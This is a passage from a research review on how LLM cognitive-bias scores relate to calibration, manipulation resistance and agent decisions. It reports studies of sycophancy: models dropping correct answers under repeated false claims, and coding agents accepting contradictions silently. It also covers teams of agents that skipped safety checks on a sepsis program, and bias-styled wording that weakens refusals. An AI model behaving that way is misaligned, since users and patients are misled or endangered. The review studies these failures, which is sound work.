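Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 to judge probabilities for 12 pairs of weather events and 12 pairs of political events. They combined each model's separate answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). For all four models, the sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, with larger deviations when a sum had more added terms than subtracted ones. The deviations were smaller for the larger models.

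The explanation they favor comes from a theory of human judgment in which a person recalls or imagines *N* cases and combines them with a prior belief centered on one half. If the underlying probability is θ and the prior has strength β, the average answer is (*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β). With *N* = 8 and β = 1, that is 0.8θ + 0.1, so 0.95 becomes 0.86 and 0.05 becomes 0.14. When probabilities are added and subtracted, each one carries this extra 0.1, so a combination that should equal zero comes to 0.1 if it has one more added term than subtracted terms.

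If θ was well calibrated, pulling the answers toward one half makes the model underconfident. But if θ was overconfident, it can improve calibration even though it makes the model incoherent. So we can't tell from the size of a model's incoherence whether its confidence is too high or too low.

### Does incoherence predict worse forecasts?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to grade forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. They built forecasters on eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave most of them 5,000 sets of logically related questions covering ten rules. They measured inconsistency partly by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency, a trader can bet against both and profit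 whichever wins.

They compared inconsistency with the Brier score on 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A and B" is compatible with A and with B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
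| "A or B" is compatible with A and with B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The second row comes closest to directly comparing a cognitive bias with forecasting accuracy, because a forecaster breaks that rule whenever it commits the conjunction fallacy. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical significance, gave higher correlations for this rule (0.72 and 0.71) and for all ten rules together (0.85 and 0.66).

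Inconsistency tracked accuracy somewhat better than the knowledge test did, so it may carry some information beyond capability, the common cause discussed in the previous section. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The sample is also small. With eight independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and in the table only the conditional-probability rule reaches that on both sets of questions. The negative correlations are not so surprising, because a forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite.

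No later study seems to have repeated this comparison with a larger set of forecasters. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two similar checks, such as whether they rated bitcoin less likely to pass $220,000 than $200,000. Because nearly every model passes these checks, they don't help much in identifying the best forecaster.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on problems with known probabilities. In one problem, a model reads the track records of several news sources and estimates the chance that a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that one of the sources is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers to these other questions combine to give the correct chance of closure, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The test measures how far a model's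 direct estimate is from the one its other answers imply.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Across the seven models, the published averages for incoherence and error correlate at about 0.57, or 0.85 by rank. Exceptions can be large. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash was more coherent than Claude Haiku 5.5, but its average error was nearly 50% larger.

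Incoherence also depends on how researchers obtain the probability. Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's distribution over its next word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. Their paper, *Beyond Calibration*, also cites work in which reducing calibration error left incoherence unchanged. Calibration is an average over many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel even when the answers to related questions conflict.

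If incoherence caused much of the inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit one or two rules at a time. The forecasts became more consistent on those rules, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried several methods on forecasts from GPT-5.1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
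|---|---|---|
| Move forecasts to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

Complete coherence improved accuracy only slightly under the first method and was associated with lower accuracy under the second. Both results are consistent with the mathematics, because the researchers calculated the Brier score only on the original questions, not on the related ones they had added. When they withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining evidence, which a bias score does not measure.

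### How well calibrated recent models are

The 98 and 82 percent in the opening example are roughly the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found similar variety among 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and saying "25 percent" every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The study concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence for separating the two qualities, because its Brier score equals the winner's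 to three decimal places and the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

A well-calibrated model should also decline or hedge when it has no good grounds for an answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested this with 3,000 questions about invented people and places, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and documents with the relevant value removed. Its measure of epistemic honesty combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids flatly stating something false, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. Fourteen models, all with extended reasoning turned off, scored between 0.31 and 0.81.

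The newer model scored higher than the older one in all four model families that allowed a comparison, by 0.052 on average. With only four pairs, even an improvement in all four gives a *p*-value of 0.125.

| Older and newer model | Declined or hedged | Calibration error on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86%, 86% | 0.52, 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 5 Sonnet | 82%, 74% | 0.40, 0.14 |
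| Llama 3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 36%, 43% | 0.46, 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 28%, 28% | 0.70, 0.37 |

Calibration improved in all four pairs, while restraint rose clearly in only one and fell in another. Across the 14 models, calibration and restraint correlated at 0.33, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so a model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily well calibrated when it does answer. The researchers chose questions the models were unlikely to know, so the calibration errors are much larger than one would expect in ordinary use. The program that sorted the replies agreed only moderately with human readers and counted too few replies as declined or hedged. Şenol and colleagues gave the models no cognitive-bias tests, so their results don't show whether anchoring or framing changed as calibration improved.

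### Using base rates and judging people who use them

A model can handle probabilities well in its own estimates and still object when someone else appears to do the same. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments with over 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns which of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also states how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers use those figures to calculate what the second estimate should be under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Both models' second estimates were close to the calculated values.

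In the last experiment, each model did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant, then answered some unrelated questions. It then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated that statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. Median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude.

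Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the two tasks are less alike than they seem. In the hospital experiment, the models nearly always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. A low accuracy rating is therefore consistent with the model's reasoning. This explanation works less well for another experiment, in which both models gave low ratings to similar statements about butchers. People other than butchers carve pigs, so having carved one does not make someone certainly a butcher.

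The results still suggest that a base-rate score from a model's own estimates would poorly predict how it grades someone else's estimates. They provide little evidence about calibration, because the researchers compared each model's answers with its other answers, not with actual outcomes. A model that uses a wrong estimate of who performs surgery can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

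### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study seems to correlate anchoring, framing or base-rate scores with calibration across the same models. Knipper and colleagues report bias scores but no measure of calibration. Paleka and colleagues' results on conjunctions come closest, but they concern forecasting accuracy.

Base-rate neglect is the bias most likely to be linked to calibration, because it directly produces wrong probabilities. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but gives a false alarm for 9 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9 percent chance of being ill. A model that ignores how rare the disease is and says 90 percent will be badly calibrated on every set of such cases, but this may not affect its confidence about history or programming.

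Tversky and Kahneman linked anchoring to estimated ranges that are too narrow. The calibration tests described here measure how confident a model is in a single answer, so they could miss this effect. A better test would be to prompt each model for ranges that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time, count how often they do, and compare the results with the models' anchoring scores. With Knipper and colleagues' 45 models, such a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.41 if the models were independent. It would also need a capability score for each model.

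## Bias scores and resistance to manipulation

A well-calibrated model can still give up a correct answer when a user insists that the answer is wrong. Manipulation can work through pressure, flattery, false authority or bad argument, and it can also make a model abandon a sound policy, such as refusing to write a backdated doctor's note. Correcting a model with good evidence is not manipulation, even though it also changes the model's answer.

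Tests that count every change of answer as a failure therefore penalize models for correcting their mistakes. A model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score on such a test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites a study in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of ten models' classifications. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. According to *PARROT* (2025), models gave way about 58 percent of the time in another benchmark, SycEval, mostly by switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

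### Sycophancy as a bias and as a safety failure

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy belongs with bias or with manipulation, which makes it hard to ask whether bias predicts manipulation. *CogBias* lists it as a response bias that comes from training on human ratings, although the study measures that family of biases by how often a model picks the first option. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores it alongside deception. Knipper and colleagues leave it out of their eight biases. Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases include the bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with a majority, which is close to sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) combines the two ideas in "framing sycophancy," a model's sensitivity to what the user's wording presupposes.

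This overlap alone can produce a correlation. Suppose a bias score is the average of eight unrelated biases that vary equally across models, and one of them is sycophancy. The average will correlate with sycophancy at 1/√8, or about 0.35, which is higher than the correlation of 0.29 between decision-making scores and bad outcomes in Pittsburgh. With four biases, it would be 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by removing sycophancy from the bias score before comparing the two.

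The overlap is harder to remove when the tests have the same form. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 45 models 20 decisions between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each decision had a neutral prompt and one that invited agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" This sycophancy test is also a framing test, because it compares a control prompt with a treatment prompt and has no correct answer. A framing score based on such items would predict this kind of sycophancy because it measures almost the same thing.

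Scoring rules can also create a negative correlation. In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed pictures to models that handle both images and text, and asked questions whose answer options were all wrong. If a model picked one, the researchers asked whether the question contained a mistake, then asked again with an instruction not to be sycophantic. A model that denied the mistake both times was labeled as having "authority bias," although no authority figure appeared in the question. One that admitted the mistake both times but still picked an option was labeled weakly sycophantic. Larger models generally showed more sycophancy and less authority bias. But each response can belong to only one category, so a model that gets better at noticing mistakes can move from authority bias to sycophancy without becoming more inclined to please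 the user.

### Agreement, flattery and opinions

Sycophancy also covers several behaviors that may have different causes. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model can agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied false agreement and flattery separately. Their main experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain the agreement.

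They then used steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. In the larger of two Qwen models, steering false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the largest side effect on flattery or justified agreement averaged 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering flattery changed its rate by 38.8 points, with an average side effect of 7.9 points. A developer could therefore reduce flattery and leave false agreement almost unchanged.

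Two behaviors with separate mechanisms can still correlate across models, for example if developers reward both in training. The available evidence suggests this correlation is weak. *PARROT* reports that the tests in Syco-bench, which measure behaviors such as taking the user's side and accepting delusions, correlate with each other at less than 0.3. If a bias score included one of these kinds of sycophancy and the safety outcome were another, the built-in correlation of 0.35 would fall to about 0.1.

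Two kinds of sycophancy may also be more closely related in some models than in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's activations when it gave way on a fact, then tested the classifier on cases where the model gave way on an opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. The two kinds of sycophancy seem to be largely the same inside Gemma but more distinct inside Llama.

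### Bias puzzles with a misleading user

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, came closest to testing bias and manipulation together. They gave probability problems to eight recent commercial models, with and without extended reasoning. The models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic cognitive tests, and they solved most well-known probability paradoxes almost perfectly. Scores on the classic tests are therefore now of little use for predicting which models will resist manipulation.

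When the researchers disguised the paradoxes with new stories, performance fell by more than 20 percent on average. One disguised problem was a variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host who knows what is behind three doors opens a losing one, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the variant, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep, which a billionaire has lost. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and opens a door with the ordinary one. The host must show the ordinary sheep if the contestant has already picked the valuable one, but shows it only half the time if the contestant has picked the car. Staying therefore wins two times in three. Several models recommended switching, which is correct in the original problem but not in this variant.

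The main test used 20 problems designed to trigger biases. Average accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. The researchers then added a wrong answer to each of the 20 problems and presented it as the user's opinion in three ways.

| What the user added | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer typical of human bias | 11% |
| The same answer with flawed reasoning written by the researchers | 7% |
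| A wrong answer and reasoning produced earlier by another model | 34% |

With 20 problems and an accuracy of 0.59, these drops amount to roughly one, one and four problems. The difference between 11 and 7 percent therefore means little, but the effect of another model's reasoning is large. Such reasoning may be persuasive because it reads like a correct solution.

Accuracy on the bias problems is a kind of bias score, so the study roughly measured both bias and resistance in the same models. Avena and colleagues found that resistance to the suggestions was only weakly correlated with performance without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers but became highly vulnerable to another model's reasoning.

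That comparison uses the absolute fall in accuracy, which makes strong models look more vulnerable. If two models start at 84 and 40 percent and each loses a quarter of its correct answers, the first falls by 21 points and the second by 10. A user also cannot push a model into a biased answer that it already gives, so the weak correlation may hide some benefit from resisting the bias in the first place. A fairer test would measure bias on one set of problems and resistance on another, with resistance measured only on questions that each model first answered correctly.

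Extended reasoning helped on the bias problems but did not clearly protect against the misleading suggestions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning reduced sycophancy in most cases but introduced it in others. Its prompts attributed claims to users or experts, and the claims attributed to experts swayed models more. Reasoning may help a model more in rejecting a bare opinion than in rejecting a plausible worked solution.

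### Resistance to different fallacies

The type of argument matters too. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoFa, a benchmark with 1,952 factual questions and about ten fallacious arguments for each. The researchers keep only the questions that a model answers correctly and on which it does not accept a false claim stated without any argument. They then present up to three arguments of one fallacy type and ask the question again after each. The resistance score is the share of these questions on which the model has not given a wrong answer after all three arguments.

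The table shows the published scores averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions. Equivocation means switching between two senses of a word. A straw man is a distorted version of the opposing view, and a red herring is an irrelevant point that distracts from the question.

| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 44% | 59% | 69% |
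| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 45% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 59% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 67% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 85% | 80% | 95% |

The largest Llama resisted appeals to authority twice as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but resisted equivocation about half as often. Across the six models, resistance to equivocation correlates at about 0.96 with resistance to straw men and at about 0.06 with resistance to appeals to authority. Six models are too few to establish how these kinds of resistance are related, and all six are now old. Still, the scores give no reason to expect one bias score to predict resistance to every kind of bad argument.

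Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist flawed reasoning better than they resist distraction and distortion. The individual scores support a narrower conclusion, because red herrings are distractions and most of the models resisted them well. Within the Llama family, larger models were more resistant overall, but equivocation remained a weakness at every size. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

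The benchmark probably makes some models look more resistant than they are. It tests a model with arguments only on questions where the model rejected the bare false claim, so the score of a model that accepts many bare claims leaves out its easiest failures. The arguments also contain invented facts, so a model that changes its answer may have accepted false evidence rather than followed a fallacy. The invented facts matter less when comparing fallacies, because the arguments about a given question draw on the same ones.

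### Repeated false claims

A manipulator can keep repeating a claim after a model rejects it. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times within a conversation, with seven models from the GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 period. The models affirmed the statements in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with four affirmations in 5,000 responses.

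GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, affirming three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. A test with a single prompt would have missed most of these failures. When GPT-3.5 failed, it sometimes resisted at first and then wavered, sometimes switched back and forth from early on, and sometimes agreed throughout. A score based only on the last reply would depend partly on when the user stopped.

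A model's knowledge also affects these results. Hedrih reports that obscure statements made up 18 percent of the prompts but a larger share of the errors. Scores on a bias test and a manipulation test could therefore correlate simply because better-informed models do better on both.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. Kelley says in the university's announcement, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, that DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that could not be reliably interpreted. Its ranking may therefore reflect its tone more than whether it gave way.

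When the researchers showed the models their own false statements in a new conversation, four of the seven models corrected every error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors. A model that rarely gives in to manipulation may not be the best at correcting itself, although four errors are too few to tell.

### Newer models and the companies that make them

In another of Parikh's experiments, users put pressure on 38 models in four-turn conversations. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for models released since mid-2025. Among the older models in Ren and colleagues' sample, however, more capable models were more sycophantic. Newer models may have had better training against sycophancy, or the two tests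 may measure different kinds of it.

A model's release date is easy to look up, so a bias score is useful only if it predicts resistance to manipulation better than the date does. The date is only a rough guide, because newer models also differ from older ones in size and training methods.

Knowing which company made a model can help predict how it resists manipulation. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered an alternative. Google's models referred to their own nature or rules at three times the average rate. A bias score would not show these differences.

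In questions about cat names and other decisions, adding the tag "right?" made some models agree up to 32 percentage points more often and others up to 32 points less often. Within every model family, the effect went from positive to negative over successive generations, from +7 to −32 points in the Claude family. But adding "maybe?" instead raised agreement above the neutral version in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average.

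A model with a strongly negative score can still be manipulated. If it reliably leans away from whatever a confident user suggests, a manipulator can get the answer they want by confidently suggesting the opposite.

Parikh also tested coding agents with instructions that contradicted the documentation in their files. OpenAI's Codex went along with the false claim without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own software and in all six in another program. Resistance can therefore depend on the software around a model, which an ordinary bias test leaves out. Six replies per agent are enough to reveal large differences but not to estimate a rate precisely.

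### Measuring both in the same models

No published study seems to have compared scores on a standard set of bias tests with how often the same models abandon correct answers under pressure. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since Malberg and colleagues' whole project cost about $40 per model and most of Parikh's tests cost a few cents per model.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how a user's biased thinking affects a model's biases. They tested eight models for nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, with no earlier user message, a neutral one, or one in which the user's thinking was biased. The neutral message increased the average magnitude of bias in seven models. Compared with the neutral message, the biased one reduced it in six models, though only slightly in one of them. Models also did not pick up the user's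 particular bias. For example, a user who anchored did not make the model anchor more than a user with a different bias did.

Across the eight models, the bias score without a user message correlates at about −0.1 with the change in that score caused by a biased message. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the initial score predicts the change. The study also measured the outcome as a bias score, which can rise without the model giving up a correct answer.

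Three of these models also appear in LoFa, which allows a rough comparison. Their average bias magnitudes were 0.350 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.424 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.433 for DeepSeek-V3. Their average resistance to the ten fallacies was about 62, 70 and 89 percent, respectively. The models with higher bias scores resisted better, the opposite of what we would expect if bias made a model easier to manipulate. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

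Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* that wording modeled on human biases can weaken models' refusals. This does not show that models with higher bias scores are more vulnerable. The wording might work equally well on models with high and low scores, or for reasons unrelated to the bias it imitates. To test this, researchers would have to measure each model's bias on harmless questions, then check whether such wording succeeds more often on models with higher scores than on equally capable models with lower ones.

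## Bias scores and the decisions of agents

A cognitive-bias vignette usually consists of one prompt and one answer. An agent may work on the same problem for hours, running code, reading the results and repeatedly deciding whether to continue. Small biases can add up over those decisions. Suppose an approach has failed, and at each checkpoint an unbiased agent has a 30 percent chance of dropping it, while a sunk-cost effect lowers that chance to 20 percent. Researchers would find a modest difference of ten percentage points in a vignette. After ten checkpoints, the unbiased agent would still be pursuing the approach in 3 percent of cases and the biased one in 11 percent.

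That calculation assumes a constant bias, but the bias could change as the agent works. A failed test may make the problem too obvious to ignore. On the other hand, the agent's own investment grows, and its context fills with its plans and the reasons it gave for them, whereas a vignette just states that a company has spent $10 million. Agents also often act in an assigned role or as part of a team, which can change what they treat as their job.

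No published study seems to have given models a standard set of bias tests and then checked whether the scores predict their decisions as agents. Researchers have mostly looked for biases and similar failures directly in the kind of work agents do. Their results can show that biases affect what agents do, but not that test scores predict it.

### Escalation of commitment in four settings

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials of a classic investment experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the original, people played a financial executive who put research money into one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had done, and divided a second sum between the two. They put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

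In the first setting, the model played an investor who put $10 million into one of two divisions, learned the results five years later, and divided another $20 million between them. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead. In the second setting, the model advised an executive who planned either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other. In the third, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, either as peers or as an executive and an assistant. In the fourth, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on that division, was getting divorced, and was paying for a child's college education.

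| Setting | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investor, own earlier choice, bad results | 500 | $4.65 million of $20 million to the original division |
| Investor, predecessor's choice, bad results | 500 | $5.18 million |
| Investor, own earlier choice, good results | 500 | $14.41 million |
| Investor, predecessor's choice, good results | 500 | $14.19 million |
| Adviser, bad results, executive wants to reinvest | 500 | 0% support |
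| Adviser, bad results, executive wants to switch | 500 | 12.6% support |
| Adviser, good results, executive wants to reinvest | 500 | 5.6% support |
| Adviser, good results, executive wants to switch | 500 | 85.8% support |
| Executive and assistant | 249 | 46.2% escalated |
| Two peers | 251 | 99.2% escalated |
| Executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | 69% of $50 million to the failing division, on average |

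The model did well in the investor setting, which is the standard vignette. After bad results, it gave the original division slightly less money when it had made the earlier choice itself. The bias score is (4.65 − 5.18)/20, or about −0.03, a small effect in the opposite direction from the one seen in people.

The adviser results are harder to interpret. The model never supported reinvesting after bad results, but it hardly ever did so after good results, when reinvesting would have been sensible. Something in the executive's wording may have made it less likely to support reinvesting in both cases. The study may also have mixed up support for the executive's plan with support for the original division.

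The behavior changed when two models deliberated in trials that all combined bad results with responsibility for the earlier choice. A single investor in that position never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. Two peers escalated in 249 of 251 trials, and an executive with an assistant escalated in 115 of 249. The exact rates are somewhat doubtful, because the study also lists 0.462 and 0.992 as the average share of money given to the consumer division. Those averages can't be right if the share across all the trials was 0.487, as the study reports.

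In the last setting, the model gave the failing division at least 60 percent of the money in 97 percent of trials. But the experiment had no control condition, such as the same story about an executive who had joined the company a month earlier. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to favor the division, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from past commitment.

### What the vignette would have forecast

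A developer who gave o4-mini only the investor vignette would have concluded that it doesn't escalate, and would have been badly wrong about how it behaves in a pair. A broader bias score would not have helped either, because o4-mini had the lowest share of biased answers of all 45 models in Knipper and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment did not test for sunk costs.

These results count against using a vignette to forecast how often one model will escalate at work, but vignettes may still be useful for comparing models. Suppose two models escalate in 5 and 15 percent of vignettes. If they escalate in 60 and 90 percent of discussions between peers, the vignette ranks them correctly, though it greatly understates how often both escalate. If the figures for discussions are 90 and 60 percent, a buyer who relied on the vignette would choose the model that escalates more. Barkett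 and colleagues tested only one model, so their results fit both possibilities. Distinguishing between them would require testing a few dozen models in the same settings.

### Narrow tasks and unreported dangers

Companies often give a model a narrow task within a larger job. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow task stops models from reporting dangers they report when asked an open question. The idea comes from research on inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on one thing miss another in plain view. In one experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

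Shin wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as air leaking into the abdomen. The table shows how often four models reported the dangerous finding under three instructions.

| Model | Report all significant findings | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
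| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The result was similar with images. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star placed over a lung when asked to count ribs, but it nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image.

Three larger models read 24 of the text descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, although it gave few usable answers to the work-up request. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, and still in 96 percent when told that mentioning it would count as failing the task.

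One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction. That defends the comparison with people, but a model told to report only the nodule has still done what the user asked. The request for a detailed work-up is better evidence, because it doesn't forbid mentioning anything else and a doctor would want to know about a second, life-threatening problem.

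The length of the answer seems to matter. Answers to one narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and almost never included the dangerous finding. When further questions about the nodule made the answers longer, Claude Haiku mentioned the finding up to 88 percent of the time, but the OpenAI models still left it out.

Shin also had a second model review GPT-4o mini's reports with an open-ended instruction to look for critical omissions. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the 24 dangerous findings on its own, and the reviewer caught all of them. The reviewer also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 scans that had no dangerous finding.

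Shin did not measure a standard bias score for any of these models, and it is hard to say which score would have predicted the omissions. Anchoring and framing tests measure whether irrelevant details influence a model too much. In these omissions, a relevant detail influenced the model too little, so a model could do well on every anchoring test and still leave out the collapsed lung.

### Teams that check less than a single agent

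A team of agents splits a project into narrow tasks, so a danger that falls outside every task can go unaddressed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the software. The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

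In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had favored. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation and attract views, goals that were also incompatible.

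On the sepsis task, teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent, but most of the other models showed smaller gaps.

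Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else in the group. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the runs they show for Mythos Preview, teams did less of all three than single agents did. Across the five models, a single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for these behaviors. By this measure, the behaviors account for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only in Opus 4.7.

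A regression like this cannot prove that the missing checks caused the worse results, because careful runs may have differed in other ways. The researchers' changes to the teams are stronger evidence. On the sepsis task, making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the safety score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. The specification alone raised the score by 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, though they did not test more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable on the news task.

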